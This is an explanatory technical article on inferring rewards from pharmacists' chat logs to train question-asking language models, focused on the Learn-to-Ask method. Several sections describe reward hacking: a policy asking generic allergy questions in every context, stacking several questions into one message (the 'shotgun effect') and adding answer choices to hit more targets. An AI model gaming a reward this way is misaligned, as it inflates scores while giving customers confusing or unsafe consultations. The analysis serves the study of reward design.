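# Inferring rewards from what experts did later, and where such rewards mislead

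## Rewards, expert records and labels made in hindsight

A hindsight reward is a score for one step of a conversation or task, computed from what an expert did afterwards. Researchers use these scores to train language models for work that takes many steps, such as questioning a customer about symptoms before recommending a medicine. The scores come from expert records, which are stored sequences of an expert's actions and the responses they received, such as chat logs. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its actions, so it needs scores, but expert records seldom include one for each action. Hindsight rewards supply the missing scores using only the record itself.

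### A pharmacist's chat

Suppose a customer asks an online pharmacy for something for her cough. The pharmacist asks how long she has had it, and she says three weeks. He asks whether she brings up phlegm, and she says no. He asks whether she gets heartburn, and she says yes, most evenings when she lies down. He recommends an antacid instead of a cough syrup.

A turn is one action by the pharmacist and the customer's response to it. The context of a turn is everything in the record before it, and the observed future is the rest of the record. A policy is a rule that maps a context to an action. Here, it is a language model that reads the chat so far and writes the next message. The reward is a number that measures how good an action was, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that its actions get higher rewards.

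The simplest reward is a single score at the end. A reviewer reads the finished chat and gives it a 1 if the recommendation suits the customer and a 0 if it does not. This chat earns a 1. The heartburn question settled the choice and the phlegm question narrowed the options, but if the pharmacist had also asked which flavour of syrup the customer likes, that question would have received the same 1. The difficulty of working out which steps deserve credit for the result is called the credit assignment problem. Averaging over thousands of chats would reveal the difference, because chats without the heartburn question would go wrong more often, but the longer the conversation, the more chats are needed.

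*DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes training a model to solve mathematics problems. In one version, the reward comes only at the end of an answer, and every token (a word or piece of a word) gets the same score, whether it belongs to the decisive step or to a detour. According to the paper, this may not be enough for complex problems, so it also tries a version with a reward after each reasoning step.

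The problem has two standard workarounds. One is to let the policy hold many conversations with a simulated customer and see which questions tend to lead to good outcomes. The other is to train a second model, a value function, to estimate from any context how well the conversation will turn out. But realistic simulated customers are hard to build, and a value function fitted to a fixed log can be badly wrong about questions that nobody in the log asked, because the log doesn't show how the customer would have answered them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a review of the field, counts this inability to try out alternatives as the most notable difficulty of learning from stored behaviour alone.

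### Copying the expert's next message

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses no reward. The trainer splits the record into pairs of a context $c_t$ and the expert's next utterance $a_t$, then adjusts the policy $\pi$ to make those utterances as probable as possible by maximising the sum of $\log \pi(a_t \mid c_t)$. In the review, SFT is a form of behaviour cloning, which dates back to ALVINN, a self-driving system from the late 1980s that imitated human drivers.

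Cloning learns an expert's tone and vocabulary well but the order of questions poorly. Suppose the model opens the cough chat by asking about phlegm, a good question that the pharmacist himself asked one turn later. The recorded next utterance is the question about duration, and SFT rewards only the probability that the model gives to that utterance. The phlegm question therefore earns no more reward than an irrelevant one would. A large log reduces this problem because other pharmacists will have opened with phlegm, and the model learns to spread its probability over the openings roughly as the log does. But the objective still doesn't identify the two openings as different ways to get the same information.

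Errors also build up, because a cloned policy trains only on contexts that experts produced. Once it asks something odd, the conversation is unlike any in its training data, and another mistake is more likely. The review cites a 2011 theorem by Ross and colleagues on how these errors accumulate. If the policy errs at a rate $\epsilon$ on the expert's own contexts, the best general guarantee on its total number of errors over $T$ turns grows as $T^2\epsilon$. If the expert can also correct the policy in contexts that the policy produces, which a stored log does not allow, the guarantee improves to $T\epsilon$. For ten turns and a 1% error rate, ignoring a constant factor, the two guarantees are 1 and 0.1 expected errors.

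*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to the same context. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. When the pairs come from an expert record, the natural preferred answer is the expert's own next question, so the problem of order can return whenever the rejected answer is a question the expert was about to ask anyway.

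### Comparing several questions from one context

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the reinforcement learning method that *DeepSeekMath* introduced, lets the model propose its own questions and scores them. For one context, the trainer samples a group of $G$ answers from the policy and gives each a reward $r_i$. The advantage of answer $i$ is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

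$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose the model proposes four replies to the customer's first message, and they earn rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.35, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The best question gets a push up, the worst a push down, and the middle two no push. In GRPO, the group average replaces the value function, which in older methods is typically a second network about as large as the policy. This saves a good deal of memory and computation.

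The advantages depend on differences in reward within the group. If all four questions earn the same reward, every numerator and the standard deviation are zero, so the formula would divide zero by zero. *ExTra* (2026) follows the usual convention of setting the advantages to zero in that case, and proves that the reward then contributes no gradient. Only a separate penalty for drifting away from a reference model can still contribute, if the trainer uses one. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reaches the same result with a small constant in the denominator, whether the answers were all right or all wrong. The paper adds that the failure is easy to miss, because loss curves and accuracy look stable even though the updates have stopped doing anything.

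The same holds when the group consists of single steps in a longer task. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) gives the formula for one step of an agent that uses software tools, with several candidate actions branching from the same context, and finds that the gradient is again zero when the actions' rewards are equal. The pharmacy's trainer therefore can't just take the final 1 from the recorded chat and give it to whatever the model asks at turn one. That 1 was a reward for the pharmacist's questions, and if all four of the model's questions received it, their rewards would be equal and GRPO would learn nothing from them. The trainer needs a rule that can score questions nobody asked in the record and distinguish between the four candidates.

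### Inferring the reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers such a rule, the reward the expert was pursuing, from the expert's behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, finding a policy that earns a given reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) set out the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". Unlike cloning, this yields a reward that can apply in situations the expert never faced. If the pharmacist's questions show that he wanted to know the cause of the cough, a new question can score well for getting at the cause. However, many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, since no action is then better than another. The algorithm in Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*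 (2004) may never recover the expert's true reward, but the policy it produces still performs close to the expert as measured by that unknown reward.

### Failed attempts as successes at something else

The word "hindsight" comes from a different line of work, in robotics. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) ask the reader to imagine learning hockey and missing the net to the right. A standard algorithm records a failure and learns almost nothing from it. A person can also conclude that the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

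Their method adds that conclusion to the training data. The policy receives a goal as part of its input, such as the place where a puck should stop. After each attempt, the algorithm stores every step with the original goal and its reward. It then stores the step again with a goal that the attempt did reach and recomputes the reward to match, so a failed attempt at one goal also serves as a successful attempt at another. *Preliminary Tests of the Anticipatory Classifier System with Hindsight Experience Replay* (2026), a recent application, describes the effect as turning a sparse reward, which the agent rarely receives, into a dense one.

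The gain from relabelling can be large. In a toy problem, the agent had to turn one string of $n$ bits into another by flipping one bit at a time, with a reward of −1 at every step until the strings matched. At forty bits there are about a trillion strings, so an agent that explores at random will almost never reach the right one. A standard deep learning agent solved the problem with up to 13 bits, and the same agent with relabelling solved it with 50. In simulation, a robot arm had to push a box, slide a puck and lift an object to a target. The basic algorithm failed at all three tasks, while the version with relabelling solved them almost perfectly.

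Two further results from Andrychowicz and colleagues bear on expert records. The best way they found to choose substitute goals for a step was to pick states reached later in the same attempt, and no other method they compared came close to mastering the sliding task. More frequent rewards do not help if they steer the agent towards the wrong behaviour. When they tried a hand-written reward for moving the object nearer to its target, none of the simple formulas they tested solved any task, and in some runs the arm learned not to touch the box at all.

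Relabelling works here because the goal affects the agent's actions but not the physics. The same actions would have sent the puck to the same spot whatever the agent was aiming at, so the new label is true.

Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, connected this trick with inverse reinforcement learning. Relabelling, in their account, means supposing that an attempt was optimal for some task and asking which task that would be. That is a question about the actor's intent, and they answer it with a probability for each candidate task $\psi$ given the attempt $\tau$:

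$$q(\psi \mid \tau) \propto p(\psi)\, \exp\Big(\sum_t r_\psi(s_t, a_t) - \log Z(\psi)\Big)$$

Here $p(\psi)$ is how likely the task was beforehand, and the sum is the reward that the attempt would have earned on that task. The term $\log Z(\psi)$ is the most that any policy could have earned on it, counting a bonus for varied behaviour. Tasks differ in difficulty, and without the subtraction nearly every attempt would look like an attempt at the easiest task. A score of 60 on a task where the maximum is 62 is better evidence of intent than a score of 80 on a task where 100 is easy to reach. Hindsight Experience Replay is the special case in which the reward is minus infinity for ending anywhere except at the goal, so all the probability falls on the place where the attempt ended.

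One experiment by Eysenbach and colleagues resembles the situation of someone with a pile of expert records. They took demonstrations of several simulated tasks, removed the labels showing which task each belonged to, and trained policies on the unlabeled demonstrations. Cloning all the demonstrations together did no better than acting at random. Inferring the task behind each demonstration, then cloning with that task as an extra input, earned far more reward. But they had a family of possible tasks to choose from, each with a known reward function, and nobody has such a list for what a pharmacist might want to find out.

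### From what happened to what the expert wanted

A trainer can do the same with an expert record. After turn one of the cough chat, the expert asks about duration, phlegm and heartburn. The trainer can treat these topics as the goals of the conversation and reward a model that asks about any of them.

The label now depends on stronger assumptions, however. The robot's label only records where the puck went. Using the pharmacist's question about heartburn as a label assumes that he asked because the answer was worth having, and that it was already worth having at turn one. Both assumptions may well be right, but the record shows only that he asked. He could have asked out of habit, or because the customer's answer about phlegm gave him the idea. The robot's method can also learn from a bad shot, since the label is still correct about where the puck went, whereas an expert's later steps are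 only as reliable a guide to what one should want as the expert who took them.

Training also uses the goal differently. The robot's policy takes its goal as an input, but a pharmacy model cannot take the pharmacist's later questions as an input, because in a live chat the pharmacist has not asked them yet. Training therefore uses those later questions only to score the model's own, and the model has to learn from the context alone which questions are likely to score well.

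Learn-to-Ask is the clearest case of this approach. Researchers at Alibaba released the method in October 2025 in *Grounded in Reality* and presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Learn-to-Ask trains a language model on pharmacists' chat logs to choose its next question and to recognise when it has asked enough, without simulated customers or a value function. At each turn, the method reads the rest of the logged chat and lists the information that the pharmacist went on to obtain, called the target set. In the cough chat, a model that asked about phlegm first would earn its reward, even though the pharmacist began with duration. The paper reports that in a live deployment, the trained model outperformed an internal expert baseline under professional audit.

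## Turning the expert's later turns into labels

At each turn, a Learn-to-Ask model produces a question for the customer and a decision to continue or stop. Training therefore needs two labels per turn, the target set for the question and a stop label (CONTINUE or STOP) for the decision. A language model called the extractor writes the target set from the rest of the logged chat, and a short rule turns that set into a stop label. *Grounded in Reality* applies this procedure only to successful dialogues, those that reached their goal. In the pharmacy, the goal is to learn enough about the symptoms to recommend a safe and suitable medicine.

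### Cutting the record at every turn

The records come from an Alibaba platform where licensed pharmacists advise customers about over-the-counter medicines. The public sample, Alibaba Group's *RealMedConv*, contains 2,000 conversations about 20 common, mild conditions, machine-translated from Chinese. The conversations typically last three to five turns.

A conversation is a sequence $u_0, a_1, u_1, a_2, u_2, \dots$, where each $u$ is a customer's message and each $a$ is a pharmacist's. For each turn $t$, the researchers split the conversation just before $a_t$ into the context, $C_{t-1}$, and the observed future, $C_t^c$, which begins with the pharmacist's actual question. A conversation with four messages from the pharmacist therefore yields four training examples, each with a longer context and a shorter future than the one before. Training on 1,600 of the conversations took 385 steps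 of 64 contexts each and went through the data four times, which implies about 6,160 distinct contexts, or just under four per conversation.

The extractor receives the goal $g$, the context and the future. Its instructions are to list the critical new medical information that the pharmacist elicited from the customer and that the context did not already contain. With $T$ for the last turn of the record, the target set is

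$$I_t^* = \begin{cases} \mathrm{Extract}(C_{t-1}, C_t^c, g) & \text{if } t < T \\ \emptyset & \text{if } t = T \end{cases}$$

and the stop label is

$$s_t^* = \begin{cases} \text{CONTINUE} & \text{if } I_t^* \neq \emptyset \text{ and } t < T \\ \text{STOP} & \text{if } I_t^* = \emptyset \text{ or } t = T \end{cases}$$

At the last turn the set is empty and the label is STOP by definition, whatever the pharmacist did or didn't know by then.

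The word "new" in the extractor's instructions prevents the model being trained from earning a reward for asking about something the customer has already mentioned. The record shows what the pharmacist asked and what the customer answered, but the word "critical" leaves the extractor to judge which answers mattered. In the experiments, the extractor was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, one of Alibaba's own open-weight language models. The researchers call it a "noisy oracle" and tune its prompt against a small collection of lists that people have checked.

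The extractor also runs separately at every cut. In principle the target set can only shrink as the conversation goes on, because each answer moves from the future into the context, but the formula doesn't enforce this. If the extractor wrongly omits an item at the first cut and lists it at the second, the same question will be scored as a miss at turn one and a hit at turn two only because the extractor was inconsistent.

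### The cough example

In the sample prompt in *Grounded in Reality*, a customer reports a cold and a bad cough. The assistant says it needs more details and asks about fever, which the customer doesn't have. The assistant then asks whether the cough is productive, meaning that it brings up phlegm, and the customer says it does and that the phlegm is yellow. The paper prints the target set for the first cut only, but the other two sets follow from the rule.

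| What the context contains | Target set | Stop label |
|---|---|---|
| A cold and a bad cough | No fever, productive cough, yellow phlegm | CONTINUE |
| The same, plus no fever | Productive cough, yellow phlegm | CONTINUE |
| The same, plus a productive cough with yellow phlegm | Empty | STOP |

The set lists what the expert found out, including the absence of fever, because a "no" can be as useful as a "yes" in choosing a medicine.

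The set shrinks from three items to two and then to none, although the expert asked only two questions. The customer mentioned the colour of the phlegm without being asked. The paper's definition covers information that the expert "sought and obtained", which strictly excludes the colour, but the sample output includes it. A model can therefore get credit for asking about the colour, even though the expert never did.

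In this case the looser reading is probably better, because the colour of phlegm is a natural thing to ask about and the expert may have skipped the question only because the customer had already answered it. *Learning to be Proactive from Missed User-Signals in Multi-turn Dialogues* builds its method on this idea. A language model searches conversations for facts that users volunteered and, for each one, writes the question that the agent should have asked. But customers also volunteer plenty of facts that have no bearing on the choice of medicine. In Learn-to-Ask, only the extractor's judgement of what is critical keeps these out of the target set.

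### Different orders, the same information

The researchers justify the target set by picturing a conversation as a walk through a graph. Each node is a piece of information that might matter for the goal, and an arrow from one node to another means that asking about the second follows naturally from asking about the first. The walk starts at the customer's opening message, and the expert can stop once the visited nodes give enough information to choose a medicine. The researchers use the graph only to explain why one kind of label should work better than another, and they never draw it or compute anything from it.

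Their example is a 35-year-old man who has had a cold for two days. Question A is whether he has a fever, question B is what his temperature is, and question C is whether he coughs. The arrow from A to B carries the answer "yes", since B makes most sense once he has said that he is feverish. One expert asks A, B and C, and another asks C, A and B. They take different paths but visit the same nodes. (The appendix gives A and B as the possible first questions. This looks like a slip for A and C, because B depends on A and the second expert opens with C.)

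SFT on the first expert's record teaches a model to open with A and gives C no credit. With DPO, pairs built from the first record might rank A above C and pairs built from the second might rank C above A, so the two sets of pairs would contradict each other. The target set at the opening is fever, temperature and cough for both records, and either opening question hits it.

The contradiction in DPO does less damage than the argument suggests. Let $m$ measure how far training has shifted the odds towards A and away from C. Each pair in which A is preferred adds $-\log \sigma(m)$ to the loss, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and each pair in which C is preferred adds $-\log \sigma(-m)$. With equal numbers of each, the loss is lowest at $m = 0$, so the model keeps its original odds, which is roughly the right result for two equally good questions. The real drawback is that the model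 learns nothing from these pairs about the advantage of both questions over a useless one. The paper's DPO baseline doesn't test the argument in any case. A language model wrote the rejected answers to be irrelevant to the conversation, so the baseline never paired A with C.

A set also discards information about which questions depend on the answers to others. Temperature is in the target set from the start, so a model can hit that target before finding out whether the man has a fever. This does little harm, because a thermometer reading answers both questions. Asking about the colour of phlegm before knowing whether there is any is clumsier, but at the first cut of the cough example it would also hit a target.

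The larger limitation is that the argument depends on two doctors with the same patient covering similar points, only in different orders. But suppose one pharmacist investigates a cough by asking about phlegm and another by asking about heartburn. Their records give different target sets for the same opening message, so the heartburn question counts as a hit only when the trainer happens to score it against the second record. Over many records, the model will learn to favour whatever most pharmacists went on to find out. The target set removes the penalty for an unusual order, but even a good question remains at a disadvantage if few experts asked it.

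### Why the record ended

The reasoning behind the stop label also comes from the graph. According to the appendix to *Grounded in Reality*, an empty target set corresponds to the point where the expert has covered enough nodes to meet the goal. But an empty set shows only that the expert obtained nothing more in that conversation. This is good evidence that the expert had enough information if they were free to continue and chose not to, but poor evidence if the customer closed the chat or the pharmacist had other customers waiting.

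Suppose the customer in the cough example leaves after saying that there is no fever. The last turn of the record then gets the label STOP, even though the pharmacist knows nothing about the type of cough. In the full record, the same context has the label CONTINUE, so training on both records would reward opposite decisions on identical text. The early exit also wrongly shrinks the target set at the opening from three items to one, so a question about phlegm, which matched a target in the full record, no longer does.

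Using only successful dialogues should exclude most cases of this kind. The paper doesn't describe how anyone checked for success, but the sample conversation on Alibaba Group's page for the dataset ends with a marker for the point where the pharmacist would have started searching for a medicine. If every record ends with that marker, every pharmacist chose to move on to a recommendation, and the data contain no customers who left halfway through the questions. Haste is harder to exclude, because a hurried pharmacist who asks two questions reaches the same marker as a thorough one who asks five.

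Carnegie Mellon University researchers take another approach to stopping in a method called CaRT. They automatically label existing data by whether the information gathered so far is sufficient, then fine-tune a model to stop when it is. These labels don't depend on why a conversation ended, but they require some way to tell when information is sufficient. Learn-to-Ask relies on the expert's decision to stop so as to avoid that requirement.

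The opposite mismatch occurs when the pharmacist keeps asking and learns nothing. If he asks whether the customer has asthma and the answer is "not sure", the extractor may have nothing to list. The published rule labels every turn with an empty target set STOP, so it gives this turn STOP even though the expert continued. Yet the appendix mentions turns with an empty set and the label CONTINUE, which the researchers omitted because there was nothing to score a question against. This remark is in a note on an experiment without the reward for stopping, and it may apply only there. Still, such turns could exist only if the researchers took the label from something other than the target set.

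The project's code also supports this. The developer chenyushuo contributed a data preparation script in which one function returns three results for each turn: whether to keep it, its target set and its decision. The script skips every turn that the function marks for removal. A plausible reading is that the decision depends on whether the conversation continued, and that the script discards turns where the conversation continued but nothing remained to find out.

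The scores in *Grounded in Reality* allow a rough check. A model's overall accuracy on the stop decision is the average of its accuracy on CONTINUE turns and on STOP turns, weighted by how common each kind is. Before training, the smaller of the two models in the experiments was right on 97.5% of CONTINUE turns, 15.5% of STOP turns and 75.1% of all turns. If $q$ is the share of turns with the label STOP, then

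$$0.975\,(1 - q) + 0.155\,q = 0.751$$

which gives a $q$ of about 27%. The larger model's scores give the same figure. Now suppose that the test conversations, like the training ones, supply just under four contexts each, and that each has exactly one STOP, at its last turn. The share would then be 26%. The two figures are so close that few conversations can have had a second STOP before the end. For this dataset, then, learning when to stop came down almost entirely to predicting where the pharmacist had ended the questions, and the label is only as good as his reasons for ending them.

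### Leaving out the standard questions

A model can exploit questions that pharmacists ask nearly everyone. Suppose that 90% of conversations include a question about allergies, usually just before the recommendation. Because the question comes late, it stays in the target set for almost every turn before the recommendation. A model could open every conversation by asking about allergies, whatever the customer said, and hit a target 90% of the time. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better. The researchers give the example of pregnancy, which doctors commonly check for before choosing a medicine. A model rewarded for asking about it might learn to do so in almost any context.

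Their remedy is to keep such generic items out of the target set. The appendix gives two ways to find them. One is to count how often each item appears in a few hundred samples and flag those above a threshold, such as 80%. The other is to have a person read a few hundred samples and note what recurs. According to the appendix, this reader would easily notice that physicians often ask about allergies, medication already used, past illness and pregnancy.

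In a log that consisted mostly of colds, fever might also pass the 80% threshold, even though the model ought to ask about it. If the trainer counts turns instead of conversations, a question's position also matters. In the cough example, fever appears in one of the two non-empty target sets, while the type of cough appears in both only because the expert asked about it later. Questions that experts ask just before the recommendation would therefore reach the threshold most easily, and those are often about safety.

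Allergies, pregnancy and current medication are standard questions because the answers can make an otherwise suitable medicine dangerous. The filter removes standard questions from the target set, so if these are all that remains to find out, the set becomes empty, which means STOP. This side effect is an inference from the published rules. The paper doesn't discuss it, and no experiment has measured it.

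Suppose the pharmacist in the cough example asks one more question, about drug allergies, and the customer reports an allergy to penicillin. The pharmacist looks for a medicine only after hearing this answer.

| Customer's latest answer | What the pharmacist went on to learn | Label without the filter | Label with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cold and a bad cough | Fever, type of cough, colour of phlegm, allergy | CONTINUE | CONTINUE |
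| No fever | Type of cough, colour of phlegm, allergy | CONTINUE | CONTINUE |
| Productive cough, yellow phlegm | Allergy | CONTINUE | STOP |
| Allergic to penicillin | Nothing | STOP | STOP |

After hearing about the yellow phlegm, the pharmacist asked about allergies. With the filter in place, a model that asked the same question would be labeled wrong, and one that went straight to a recommendation would be labeled right. The filter was meant to stop the model from asking about allergies regardless of context, but combined with the stop rule, it would train the model to skip the question even when the expert had asked it.

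The effect is milder if the researchers discarded turns where the set was empty but the conversation continued, as the appendix and the code suggest they may have. In that case, the turn after the yellow phlegm is not in the training data, so the model gets no reward there for either asking about allergies or stopping, and has to generalise from the turns before and after it. The estimate of about one STOP per conversation fits this version better than the published rule, unless standard questions rarely came last.

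Some pharmacists ask about previous medication first. In the sample conversation from Alibaba Group, a customer complains of a sore throat and a headache, and the pharmacist starts by asking whether they have taken any medication. If previous medication were filtered out, that question would no longer match a target. The label would remain CONTINUE while there were still symptoms to ask about, so the model would learn to skip the question but not to stop too soon.

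None of these versions of the target set gives the model a reason to ask the standard questions. The model would have to have learned to ask them in earlier training, or the surrounding system would have to ask them. A pharmacy could show every customer a fixed form about allergies, pregnancy and current medication before the chat begins. A form handles questions that are the same for everyone at least as well as a trained policy does. As future work, the paper proposes a penalty for any conversation that ends without a critical safety question, such as one about allergies, even if the human expert omitted it. That proposal attributes the omission to the expert, but the filter can also remove a question that the expert did ask.

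Another option is to leave the target set alone and give generic questions a low score. AgentJet's *Learning to Ask*, a tutorial that applies the method to the same dataset with a different training framework, scores a question 0.1 out of 1 if it could apply to almost any symptom. If the allergy item stayed in the set, the turn after the yellow phlegm would still be labeled CONTINUE, but the model would get little reward for asking about allergies there, since an irrelevant question scores zero. The grader's instructions would also conflict, because the tutorial gives full marks to any question that directly asks about a listed item.

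Both remedies treat the allergy question as equally generic throughout the conversation, although it is a poor way to open a chat about a cough and a necessary question before recommending a medicine. A trainer could instead leave the standard items out of the targets until no specific ones remain. A model that opened by asking about allergies would then match no target, while one that asked about them after hearing about the yellow phlegm would match the only target left.

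## Scoring a new action and training on the score

Once every context has a target set and a stop label, a trainer can reward messages that appear nowhere in the record. The policy's message is either a question with two or three answer choices or a marker that ends the questioning. Another language model, the grader, compares the question with the target set. The decision to continue or stop needs no grader, because code can check whether the message contains the stop marker. *Grounded in Reality* used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as both the extractor and the grader in its experiments.

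### The reward formula

The question score, $R_a$, is 1 if the question asks precisely about an item in the target set, 0.5 if it is relevant but not precise, and 0 if it is irrelevant. The stop score, $R_s$, is 1 if the model's decision matches the stop label and 0 if it doesn't. The total reward is

$$R = R_s\,(1 + \beta R_a) + \Omega$$

where $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the weight of the question score. The 1 inside the brackets means that a correct decision to continue earns something even when the question misses. The last term, $\Omega$, is for format. When the model rightly continues, $\Omega$ is 1 for a single question, 0.5 for two and 0 for three or more. When it rightly stops, $\Omega$ is 1 if the message consists of the stop marker alone. A wrong decision gets no format credit, so its total is zero.

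The paper doesn't give a value for $\beta$. Sample code for the method from AgentScope, an open-source framework for building AI agents, sets it to 2. The code also gives a correct stop a question score of 1, which the formula leaves open because there is no question to score. These are the resulting rewards:

| Stop label | Model's message | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| CONTINUE | One question, precisely on a target | 4 |
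| CONTINUE | Two questions, at least one precisely on a target | 3.5 |
| CONTINUE | One question, relevant but not precise | 3 |
| CONTINUE | One irrelevant question | 2 |
| CONTINUE | Stop marker | 0 |
| STOP | Stop marker alone | 4 |
| STOP | Any question | 0 |

The published scores show that the experiments used the same values. After training, the smaller model continued on 94.4% of CONTINUE turns, with an average question score of 0.665. It stopped on 92.6% of STOP turns, and its format score averaged 0.915. If 27.3% of turns have the label STOP, as its scores before training imply, its average reward should be

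$$0.727 \times 0.944 \times (1 + 2 \times 0.665) + 0.273 \times 0.926 \times 3 + 0.915 \approx 3.27$$

and the paper reports 3.272.

The researchers multiply by the stop score so that a good question gets no reward at the wrong time, for instance after the expert has learned enough. Adding the scores would have much the same effect. If the model stops too early, it has asked no question to score. If it continues too long, the target set is empty, so its question can't match anything. The exception is a message that contains both a question and the stop marker. AgentScope's code has an option to add the scores, but it still sets every score to zero after a wrong decision, so the option only halves the weight of the question score.

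The experiments fit this reasoning. Replacing multiplication with addition lowered the average reward from 3.27 to 3.20 for the smaller model and raised it from 3.15 to 3.19 for the larger one. The researchers credit multiplication with a slight but consistent advantage, which the larger model's figures don't support.

### One group of five messages

In the Learn-to-Ask experiments, each GRPO group had five messages. At the start of the cough example, the target set contains the absence of fever, the productive cough and the yellow phlegm. Suppose the model writes four different questions and one stop marker, and the grader marks the allergy question as irrelevant to the targets.

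| Message | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about fever | 1 × (1 + 2 × 1) + 1 = 4 | +0.75 |
| Asks whether the cough is productive | 1 × (1 + 2 × 1) + 1 = 4 | +0.75 |
| Asks about the colour of the phlegm | 1 × (1 + 2 × 1) + 1 = 4 | +0.75 |
| Asks about allergies | 1 × (1 + 2 × 0) + 1 = 2 | −0.5 |
| Stops | 0 | −1.75 |

The mean reward is 2.8 and the standard deviation is 1.6. Training makes all three questions on the list more likely by the same amount, regardless of the order in which the expert asked them. This includes the question about phlegm, even though only the expert's later turns reveal any phlegm.

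The allergy question becomes less likely because this expert didn't ask it. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the customer has an allergy or whether the answer would have changed the recommendation. With the filter for generic items, the result would be the same even if the expert had asked.

$\beta$ determines whether GRPO makes a question more or less likely when it is off the list but better than stopping. With $\beta$ at 0.2, the three matching questions would earn 2.2 each and the allergy question would still earn 2. The mean would be 1.72, so the allergy question would have an advantage of about +0.32 and become more likely. In this group, its advantage is positive whenever $\beta$ is below $2/3$, because avoiding a premature stop then counts for more than finding the right question.

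An advantage also depends on the other messages in the group, so a single grading error has a larger effect when the true rewards are close together. Suppose all five questions are on target, but the grader mistakenly gives one of them half credit. The rewards are then 4, 4, 4, 4 and 3, with a standard deviation of only 0.4, and the misjudged question gets an advantage of −2. GRPO therefore pushes this good question down harder than it pushed down the premature stop in the first group.

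At the end of a record, where the label is STOP, a stop earns 4 and every question earns 0. If one of the five messages in a group stops, its advantage is +2 and the others get −0.5. If none stops, all the rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. Before training, the smaller model stopped on 15.5% of these turns. At that rate, five independent messages would all fail to stop 43% of the time ($0.845^5$), and the share would be higher if the model stopped less often in some contexts than in others. So a large part of the data on stopping probably had no effect early in training.

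### Calibrating the prompts

The extractor, the grader and the policy each follow a written prompt, and small changes in wording can alter the target sets and scores. The researchers tune the three prompts with a procedure called Auto-Prompt. A language model varies a prompt by rephrasing it or by adding and removing examples. The procedure tests each variation on a calibration set, keeps the one with the best results and repeats the process from there.

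The best prompt for the extractor is the one with the highest F1 score against lists that people have checked. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the extractor's items that are on the checked list, and recall, the share of the checked list that the extractor found. Suppose the checked list for the cough example contains fever, type of cough and colour of phlegm, and the extractor returns fever, type of cough and the customer's age. Two items match, so precision, recall and F1 are all 2/3.

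The grader is evaluated by its mean squared error against scores that people assigned. If people score four questions 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the grader scores them 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the error is $0.5^2/4$, or about 0.06. The sampling prompt, which tells the policy how to write its messages, has no human reference, so Auto-Prompt chooses the version whose messages earn the highest average reward from the grader.

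The researchers publish results only for the sampling prompt. Thirty rounds of tuning raised the average reward on 100 calibration examples from 2.69 to 3.07, but training erased most of the difference. The smaller model ended at 3.21 with the tuned prompt and 3.27 with a handwritten one, and the larger model at 3.17 and 3.15. The extractor and the grader determine what training rewards, but the researchers report no F1 score or squared error for them and describe the human-checked sets only as small. The researchers consider the procedure more valuable in the live service, where people review ambiguous or low-scoring conversations, add them to the checked sets and retrain the model.

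Even a perfect F1 score would show only that the extractor takes the same information from the record as the annotators do. Suppose a pharmacist always asks whether a cough started at home or at work, but the answer never affects his recommendation. If the annotators list that detail because he evidently wanted to know it, an extractor that matches them will list it too, and the model will earn 4 for asking.

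Annotators who know the subject could remove that item as unimportant. Omissions would be harder for them to fix, because the extractor's instructions limit the list to information that the customer gave later in the same record. If the pharmacist never asked about blood-pressure tablets, rewording the extraction prompt will not add them to the list. New rules, such as the safety guidelines the researchers mention, can be added to the grader's prompt, but that part of the reward then comes from the rules rather than from what the expert did.

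### Several questions in one message

The grader gives full credit if a message asks about any item in the target set. Without a format term, the policy would hit a target most easily by asking ten questions at once, which the researchers call the "shotgun effect". They prompt the policy to ask exactly one question, and the format term $\Omega$ subtracts half a point for a second question and a full point for three or more.

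This penalizes extra questions, but asking one can still raise the expected reward. Suppose the model can tell that the pharmacist went on to ask about either fever or phlegm, with even odds, and that a wrong guess scores zero. A single question has an expected reward of $1 + 2 \times 0.5 + 1 = 3$, while asking both gives $1 + 2 + 0.5 = 3.5$ every time. If a wrong guess gets half credit instead, a single question also averages 3.5, so asking both has no advantage. In general, with $\beta$ at 2, a second question increases the expected reward when it raises the expected question score by more than 0.25.

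The larger gap in the rule is that it counts questions, not the things they ask about. "Do you have a fever, phlegm or a sore throat?" counts as one question but has three chances to match a target. The answer choices add more chances, since each can name a different symptom. The sampling prompt that Auto-Prompt chose for its high reward asks for three or four answer choices, while the handwritten prompt asked for two or three. The researchers don't explain the change, and it may be an accident of rephrasing, but a search for the highest reward would favour extra choices if they led to more matches.

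An example in AgentJet's tutorial looks like a question of this kind. A customer reports a midge bite, and the trained model asks in one sentence about itching or redness, whether the bite has failed to heal and whether the customer scratches it often. The answer choices add pain, swelling and the time of day. The tutorial presents this message as more precise than those from earlier in training. It doesn't give the target set, so readers can't tell whether the question's breadth raised its score. But a customer whose bite itches without being red, or who has stopped scratching, would have trouble choosing an answer, and the pharmacist would have trouble interpreting it.

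Combining questions sometimes makes sense. A customer can easily tick several symptoms on a list, and a pharmacist in a hurry might prefer that to five separate exchanges. But nobody answers the question during training, and the score depends only on the message and the target set, so a combined question earns the same reward whether it is easy to answer or very confusing.

### Half credit for vague questions

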